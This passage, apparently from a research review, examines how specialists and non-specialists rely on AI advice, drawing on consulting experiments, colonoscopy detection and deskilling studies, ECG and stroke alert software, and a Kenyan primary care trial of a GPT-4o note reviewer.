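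About half the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those given GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders scored their answers more than 30% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier unaided task improved the most, though the top half improved too.

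The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Details in some interview notes changed the answer that seemed clear from the figures in a spreadsheet.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
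| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 made worse recommendations than those without it, but argued for them better. Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence. After statistical adjustment, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about seven and right recommendations written without it scored about six, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have preferred the wrong ones.

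MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The shorter times fit that explanation but do not prove that people checked less, because GPT-4 also saves time on writing. The course may have made the problem worse, although the difference between the two groups with GPT-4 was only borderline statistically significant.

Like other experiments with planted errors, this one cannot show how often such failures occur at work. It also does not settle who loses most, because it compares stronger and weaker consultants only on tasks that suited GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite two experiments with opposite results. Among law students taking exams, the weakest benefited greatly from AI and the strongest did worse with it. Among small-business owners in Kenya, the stronger ones benefited from AI advice, while the weaker ones tended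 to do worse when they followed it. One possible reason is that the students could take their questions from the exam, whereas the business owners had to work out what to ask and then decide which suggestions suited their business.

### Near and distant occupations

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI helps people from a neighbouring occupation more than people from a distant one. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology firm, each planned and then wrote an article for its website. Some were the site's regular writers, some were marketing specialists who had never written such articles, and some were software developers and data scientists. The researchers gave an AI tool to randomly selected members of each group, and executives scored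 the work from 1 to 5.

| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote articles about as well as the writers did. The developers and data scientists wrote worse articles, and they scored no higher with AI than without it (3.42). If the researchers divided people evenly, each average comes from only about 13 people, so the small differences mean little.

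Interviews suggested that the technologists could not tell good marketing copy from bad. In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) describe how the technologists shortened the AI's drafts too much and cut the appeals to customers, because they valued brief and direct writing. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. Harvard Business Review, however, reports that many technologists pasted in what the AI had suggested. Better drafts would help people who paste them in, but those who spoil good drafts might do better to leave them alone. Scoring the AI's unedited drafts alongside the finished articles would help show which problem was more serious.

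The result suggests that people need only part of a specialist's knowledge to use advice well. The marketing specialists had never written these articles, but they knew what a good one looked like. However, this may not apply to medicine, because a diagnosis is not a matter of taste, whereas the executives' scores depended on the firm's taste in marketing.

### Better work without better understanding

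A trial by the AI company Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, found that people can complete a task with AI but learn less from doing it. This bears on whether non-specialists can learn enough from a system to check it later. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). They completed two coding tasks using Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

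People who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an assistant's work.

In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes such users as "borrowing skills from the AI". The engineers had spent less than half an hour on the tasks, though, and the quiz did not test whether they could catch an assistant's mistakes. The trial shows a loss of learning, which could make them less likely to catch mistakes later.

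How people use an assistant may matter more than whether they have one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews similar experiments. Across trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse afterwards without it, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a supervised experiment with 211 people that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had asked it to write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

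In all these comparisons, participants chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may have asked better questions. Still, the positive result shows that assistance does not always prevent learning.

### Four ways for a non-specialist to go wrong

Some participants in these experiments made mistakes before the system gave any advice, for example by asking the wrong question. Several participants in Bean and colleagues' study asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress. A chatbot can truthfully answer yes without mentioning a more dangerous cause. A doctor would know to ask what else could be causing the symptom.

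A person can also ask a good question but leave out a vital fact. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Patients leave things out with human doctors too, which is why doctors learn to interview them. A chatbot could make up for some of these omissions by asking more questions, but more medical knowledge alone might not help.

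The third kind of mistake is failing to recognise an error in the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only one answer, and the bad one would have sounded reasonable to anyone who thought the problem was a migraine. But lay people can catch some errors. One chatbot recommended the Australian emergency number, which someone in Britain is likely to notice is wrong. Some participants also steered the conversation away from mistakes, and one withheld information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions.

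Unwarranted confidence makes the other mistakes harder to correct, because a person who feels sure has no reason to seek a second opinion. One of Bean and colleagues' participants justified a decision by saying the AI had seemed confident. In the experiment with moles, plain-language explanations of wrong answers weakened the link between how sure people felt and how often they were right, whereas for the physicians such explanations strengthened it. The tasks differed, but people with medical knowledge can plausibly use an explanation to find reasons for doubt.

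Strictly speaking, only the failure to recognise an error is over-reliance. Tests of accuracy usually supply the right question and all the relevant facts, so they miss the mistakes users make earlier, when deciding what to ask and which facts to give. Replacing the users with a second AI model does not solve this. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its results also did not predict which medical problems real people would find difficult.

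## Specialists using accurate systems in routine care

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but they do not show what happens when specialists use an accurate system on ordinary patients for months. The best evidence on routine use comes from colonoscopy, because researchers have measured both how much a system helps doctors and how well the same doctors perform when the system is off.

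In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them on the spot. Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the live video and marks suspected polyps. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a Taiwanese trial, used a system that sounds an alert and draws a blue box on a second monitor. An endoscopist can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but gets no prompt to look when the system misses a polyp.

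The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't account for patients whose adenomas the endoscopist missed, because nobody knows how many there are. It also depends on who the patients are, and a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts as much as one that finds five large ones.

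In most randomised trials, CADe has raised the detection rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients, and three commercial systems raised the rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 trials in which endoscopists using CADe found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it.

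Endoscopists who already find many adenomas may gain less from computer-aided detection (CADe). *Late-breaking trials in IBD* summarises a trial with 1,373 participants in which the adenoma detection rate was 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without it. ReachMD reports no significant gain among experienced endoscopists in German private practices. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no improvement and did not keep it.

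### Polish endoscopists without the system

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using CADe in late 2021. The system then turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months or so before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the system.

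The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

They did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, and they found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the physician Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small polyps. But the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect on cancer detection.

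Budzyń and colleagues call this a deskilling risk, but a lapse in attention would produce the same figures. An endoscopist with 28 years' practice seems unlikely to forget what a polyp looks like within three months, especially while still working unaided on many days. The researchers themselves suggest that the endoscopists may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the system. In a letter to the journal, the Israeli gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov similarly worry that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the image when they had CADe.

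In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder explanation, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can rely on the system to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about each polyp. That would be a sensible division of labour while the system is on. The Polish researchers did not measure those other skills, so their data cannot show whether this happened.

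### Other explanations for the fall

The patients were also younger after the system arrived, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. This should have lowered detection, because endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients had reached 60 made almost no difference to the result. However, the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for how likely each patient was to have an adenoma.

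Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without CADe, rose from 795 to 1,382. People from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The endoscopists may also have rushed, although they had less screening to do, so their total workload may not have grown. The researchers had no records of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to show whether they rushed.

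The examinations with the system on are another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which was also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. An earlier trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. If only unaided work had suffered, detection with the system on should have risen above 28.4%. Either the endoscopists became less careful both with and without the system, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

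Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that CADe may have looked good in randomised trials partly because using it made endoscopists worse in the unaided examinations that served as the comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided endoscopists in each trial had been using CADe. Zhou also says the Polish paper does not make clear whether random assignment placed every later patient in the unaided group.

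Chance may have exaggerated the fall too, because any group that has an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three. This could explain why the centre with the highest original rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 points while the two centres that started at about 22% dropped much less. Siddique instead takes the difference as a sign that the best performers have the most to lose, which fits the theory that good checkers lose most by checking less. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Among the 14 men, the fall from 25.2% to 22.4% was not statistically significant.

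In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori fairly describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. The study gives good reason to measure unaided performance, but a before-and-after comparison with no control sites cannot establish that CADe caused the fall.

### Attempts to find the same effect

In an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Researchers in Norway and Japan also measured unaided detection after endoscopists had used CADe and found no similar fall.

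In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without computer-aided detection (CADe), then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

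The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using CADe and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. After adjustment, the seven less experienced endoscopists also performed about as well at the end as at the start, though they did clearly better while using the system. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points. The measure also would not detect a decline in finding tiny polyps, which may be what worsened among the Polish endoscopists. CADe did not improve the experienced Norwegians' results while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

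Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Norwegians had stopped using CADe altogether when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still switching between days with it and days without it. Attention might lapse while people are switching and recover once they know they will be working without the system. If so, a hospital where the system is available only some of the time would have more to worry about than one that removes it.

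In Japan, Okumura and colleagues tracked detection for three years after CADe was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline, and that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

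### American veterans' hospitals with the system

The strongest evidence of benefit in routine care comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. Between October 2022 and February 2023, it installed CADe devices at 42 randomly selected facilities. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared these with 97 facilities that did not receive the devices, using records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

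The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 1,700 more patients with an adenoma found among the 35,399 examined at equipped sites after the devices arrived.

At least in these hospitals, most of the gain from CADe must be real, and not a result of the devices weakening endoscopists' unaided work. The endoscopists at the control sites had not received the devices, so the devices could not have made them worse. The equipped sites also improved on their own earlier results.

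Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, that he had expected weaker endoscopists to gain more. But adenoma detection rates rose by a similar amount for endoscopists at all starting levels, even above 65%, which suggests that CADe can help the best performers too. Of the endoscopists who had started below a benchmark of 40%, 55% reached it with the devices, compared with 20% at control sites.

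The endoscopists also did not seem to act on many false alarms. After adjustment, they removed harmless tissue about as often at sites with the system as at sites without it. This matches the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which experienced readers judged false alarms fairly well.

The American and Polish studies mostly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they may seem to. Dominitz and colleagues measured detection with the system available, while Budzyń and colleagues measured it with the system off. The table lists what each group measured.

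| | Before the system | With the system | Without it, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| US veterans, equipped sites | 50.7% | 54.9% | Not measured |

An endoscopist could improve from 51% to 55% with the system and drop to 45% when it breaks down, and the American figures would show only the improvement. Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined. The first two columns for Poland and the US differ, since detection with the system rose in one country but not in the other. However, the countries' patients and starting rates were very different, and the Polish centres had no control group to show what would have happened without CADe.

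How much a loss of unaided skill matters depends on how often people work unaided. Suppose using CADe adds 4.9 points when it is on and leads to a loss of 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group would still benefit if endoscopists used it in more than about 55% of examinations. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists who had the devices, about three-quarters said they used them in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. These figures support installing CADe, even on the pessimistic assumption that the whole Polish fall was real and would occur elsewhere.

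The calculation is less reassuring for trainees, who may never learn to find adenomas unaided. An editorial published with the American study, which Calafiore (2026) describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that CADe could be a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until they have to work without it.

### A trial that concealed the comparison

Endoscopists in most CADe trials knew that researchers were comparing their work with and without the software. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, found that none of the detection trials it covered were blinded. It also warns of the Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently when they know someone is observing them. Endoscopists might search harder in whichever condition they favour, with the software or without it.

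Daniel von Renteln, a gastroenterologist in Montreal, and his colleagues designed a randomised trial to reduce this problem and presented it in 2026. A registry entry that lists von Renteln as a contact appears to describe the same trial. According to Veeva, the plan was to assign 1,596 patients to either a room with a CADe device or an ordinary room. According to Syfrah, the patients, the endoscopists and the people assessing the results would not know the allocation. Endoscopists can see whether boxes appear on the screen, so the trial presumably concealed the comparison rather than the device.

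According to MedPath, the researchers also planned to count how many examination reports mentioned CADe use. This suggests that endoscopists could leave the device off. If so, the trial tests the effect of having CADe available, as the American study did. A small gain could then mean that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit, or that many endoscopists ignored the device. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists after the trial. Some had switched CADe off because of false alarms. The article does not give the trial's detection rates.

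### From more adenomas to fewer cancers

Finding more adenomas is useful only if it prevents cancer. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against CADe because it was very uncertain about the effect on cancer cases and deaths. Siddique says that an earlier draft favoured CADe and that the association changed it after heavy public comment.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that CADe may distract endoscopists from serious polyps by marking tiny ones. It points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas without CADe than with it, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often without it.

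That would be serious if true, but distraction is an unlikely explanation for missing half the cancers, because cancers are usually the easiest growths to see. The Japanese study was observational, so patients at higher risk may have been more likely to have an unaided examination, even though the groups' recorded characteristics were similar.

Randomised evidence is less alarming but mixed. In the trial with 1,373 participants, endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients with CADe and 7.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a pooled analysis of 22 studies, cited by Zhou, found advanced growths or cancers in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without it. Dominitz and colleagues found no significant difference in cancers detected.

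A better test is to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear examination and before the next one is due. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that, in a large set of US health records, the rate of interval bowel cancer after AI-assisted colonoscopy was nearly half that under earlier practice. However, equipment and technique may have improved over the same period, and patients examined more recently may have had less time to develop a cancer. Calafiore reports that a large European trial is now comparing cancer cases and deaths directly.

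### Errors that an average can hide

Even a trial that finds fewer cancers would not show that specialists are catching the system's errors. Suppose a software update had made CADe overlook one unusual kind of flat adenoma, present in one patient in 500, and endoscopists had stopped noticing it too. They would have missed that adenoma in about 70 of the patients examined at the equipped veterans' hospitals. The detection rate would have fallen by at most 0.2 percentage points, well within the study's margin of error. It would not have fallen at all if each of those patients also had an ordinary adenoma that the endoscopist found.

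Errors of this kind are in one way worse than ordinary human misses, because the same software would overlook the same kind of adenoma in every hospital that uses it. Endoscopists differ, so one may find an adenoma that another overlooked.

In breast screening, too, the readers tested by Taib and colleagues did much worse on cancers that the software had missed, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many such cases. Randomised screening trials, such as Sweden's MASAI, can test AI-supported reading at the error rates found in practice and count interval cancers, some of which both the software and the radiologists missed.

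An example shows what such a trial could and could not detect. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer. Radiologists working without software find 75 of the cancers, and the other 25 appear later. With software that marks 90 of the cancers, the radiologists act on 80 of the marks. If they also find seven of the ten unmarked cancers, 13 cancers will appear later. If they have become complacent and find only four of the ten, 16 will.

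Both figures are far better than 25, so the trial would show a benefit from the software whether or not the radiologists had stopped looking carefully. Patients would be better off, but the trial would not reveal the three extra missed cancers, because it has no group of radiologists who use the software without being influenced by it. A hospital would therefore have to detect these misses some other way before it could work to prevent them.

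To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know what the system showed in each case, what the specialist did and what was really there. Routine records seldom contain all of this. Dominitz and colleagues could not tell in which examinations the endoscopists had used CADe.

EndoQ, a European research project, studied software that detects polyps in 946 patients at nine centres. *Clinical Impact of AI-Assisted Polyp Detection Published in Gut*, from EndoQ, explains that a second person watched the software's output during each colonoscopy while the endoscopist worked without seeing it. The researchers could then identify polyps that only the software or only the endoscopist had found.

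This design shows how often an independent endoscopist would find polyps that the software misses. It cannot show whether the same endoscopist would still find them after months of seeing the software's boxes, but researchers could test this by repeating the measurement before and after a hospital adopts CADe. The design also cannot detect polyps that both the endoscopist and the software miss. Finding those would require a further check, such as another colonoscopy soon afterwards, which few patients would want.

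## Non-specialists using clinical systems in practice

Many people who use clinical systems have less skill to fall back on than an endoscopist, who can find a polyp without software. Their level of skill varies widely. Doctors who are not heart specialists use software to read electrocardiograms, and other software alerts stroke teams about brain scans. In Kenya, software reviews the notes of clinicians who are not physicians. In some primary care clinics, staff with no training in eye care run an automatic test for eye disease.

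### Heart traces with a printed diagnosis

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. Most modern machines also suggest a diagnosis, which the doctor who ordered the test should check. Doctors learn to read ECGs, but those outside cardiology may not read them well enough to spot a subtle mistake. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, is a particular worry because doctors often treat the condition with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

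Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-examined 2,298 ECGs that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), from 382 of the 1,085 patients. For 92 of these 382 patients, the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Thirty-nine patients then received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Doctors gave 43 patients a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation because of the wrong reading.

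These doctors caught about 76% of the software's errors, but about 40% of the errors they missed led to wrong treatment. The software is now more than 20 years old, so its error rate is out of date.

A later study found fewer errors by ECG software, but doctors corrected a smaller share of them. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) checked ECGs from 988 primary care patients in southern Sweden whom the software had diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm, atrial flutter. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 patients. The researchers found the doctor's interpretation for 77 of them, and the doctor had corrected the software in 41 of those cases.

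A hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues cite, points to another explanation for this result, though we would also expect it if better software made doctors careless.

| Study | Setting | Software's diagnoses that were wrong | Errors that doctors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 76% |
| Hwan Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 85% |
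| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 53% |

The software was wrong equally often in the second and third studies, yet the hospital doctors corrected far more of its errors. Skill at reading ECGs, or easier access to a cardiologist, may therefore matter more than the software's accuracy. But the three studies used different software and patients, so they can't show whether this is true.

Some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes without the software. In a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, described by Lindow and colleagues, junior hospital doctors read ECGs with and without a computer's diagnosis. A correct diagnosis raised the share they read correctly from 53% to 68%, while a wrong one lowered it from 57% to 48%. Even without the wrong diagnosis, they misread 43% of those ECGs.

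About 4% of the Swedish patients were left with a false diagnosis, compared with 8% of Bogun's patients, even though the catch rate was lower in the Swedish study. Bogun's patients had about two ECGs each and so more chances of an error. Twelve Swedish patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None of them had a recorded major bleed, and five later received the right diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. Primary care doctors asked a cardiologist about the ECG in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis in all nine.

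How well machines read ECGs depends on the software, the patients and the question. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a 2025 review, found that newer AI models had higher sensitivity and specificity than human readers in the comparisons it covered. But *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, also from 2025, found errors in about 39% of automatic readings from 526 patients, counting errors in any kind of finding.

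Results for atrial fibrillation vary too. In *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* (2025), cardiologists confirmed 78% of an AI system's diagnoses in 8,528 short recordings, and the system was correct on 98% of the recordings it cleared. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2026), which covered people with abnormally thick heart muscle, almost 97% of atrial fibrillation diagnoses were correct, but the system missed many patients with atrial fibrillation, whom a doctor checking only the positive results would not find.

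Older software can also label an ECG "normal" during a heart attack. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (2025) reviewed 42 patients with a blocked heart artery who had at least one such ECG. A newer AI model recognised the heart attack on the first ECG in 81% of them. Every patient had a blocked artery, so the study could not measure how often the model raises false alarms. Some doctors argue that ECGs labelled normal need no immediate review, but patients like these would then wait longer for a doctor to read their ECGs.

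### Stroke alerts and the meaning of silence

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries. Specialists can often remove the clot, but brain cells die while the patient waits. Many hospitals therefore use software that analyses brain scans and alerts staff when it detects a possible blockage. The radiologist reads the flagged scans first and then all the others.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised imaging software for suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries only to put scans in order of urgency. In April 2022 it reminded health care providers of this limit, because information from real-world use suggested that some might not know about it. The FDA's letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), tells providers not to base any diagnosis on the software, which cannot rule out a blockage and may not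 cover every artery. It warns that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, but gives no count of misuse and describes no patient harmed by it.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal suggested that over-reliance might arise because the various doctors who treat strokes are in a hurry, and some have less practice than radiologists at reading scans of the brain's arteries, though they know the arteries well. Finding a blockage can mean tracing tiny branches through many slices of the image, which is especially hard on a phone in a bright room.

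In those conditions, doctors could come to treat a notification as a diagnosis without anyone deciding that they should. An alert shows a doctor where to look. After many alerts have led to clots, the doctor may start to see the alert itself as the finding. The doctor may also come to expect an alert whenever there is a clot, and so take the absence of an alert as a negative result.

But the software may also give no alert because the clot is in an artery it does not cover, or because it missed the clot. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (2026) compared two commercial products on 176 patients at a Korean stroke centre, 53 of whom had a blockage. Each product missed nine of the 53, and about 7% of the patients it did not flag had a blockage. Both products missed the same six patients, so using them together would have reduced the misses only from nine to six.

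The software's main weakness is detecting blockages in smaller arteries. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation in which software found only 69% of blockages in the second segment of the brain's middle artery, compared with more than 87% in the first. In *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* (2023), a hospital that relied on the software alone would have missed 11 treatable blockages, eight of them in that second segment. Most such products were intended only for the larger arteries, so a doctor who takes no alert to mean no blockage anywhere in the brain is unknowingly using the software beyond its intended purpose.

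Radiologists who use the software correctly still read the scans it doesn't flag, so they should find a blockage it misses, though perhaps late. *Deep-learning based detection of vessel occlusions on CT-angiography* (2023) points out that a patient whose blockage the software misses may wrongly get a lower priority. The harm would be greater if the stroke team stood down before the radiologist had read the scan.

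The alerts save time for many patients. *VALIDATE*, a study of 14,116 suspected strokes at 166 US facilities, found that specialists heard about patients 39.5 minutes sooner at facilities with the software. The facilities were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. At four centres in and around Houston, treatment began 11 minutes sooner once the software was introduced, according to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces treatment times in stroke patients*. Few studies have shown that patients recover better as a result. It is also unclear how common misuse is, because *Automated vessel occlusion software in acute ischemic stroke* (2025) reports a surprising lack of information about who uses these products.

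### A second look at Kenyan clinicians' notes

In Kenya, much of the primary care is provided by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. They are qualified to see patients alone, so they are non-specialists in a different sense from a nurse reading an X-ray. But they treat almost every kind of illness, often with no senior colleague to ask.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The clinical officer examines the patient and types notes as usual. Each time the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the language model GPT-4o reviews the notes so far. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read and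 acknowledge it but can still reject the advice.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She received a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri did not have to trust the software about the boy's heart, because it suggested a check she knew how to do.

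*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda reached this design by trial and error. In the first version, officers had to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tested a version that reviewed the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Too many red alerts were also a problem, because officers might start to ignore them.

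Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

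Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the tool may have made no difference. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585.

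The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious for clinics where only 2% of treatments fail. Michigan Public quotes co-author Bilal Mateen as saying a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does.

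The officers' written work clearly improved with AI Consult. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high when officers had it. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. The trial found no significant difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure or malnutrition, though some of those comparisons involved few patients.

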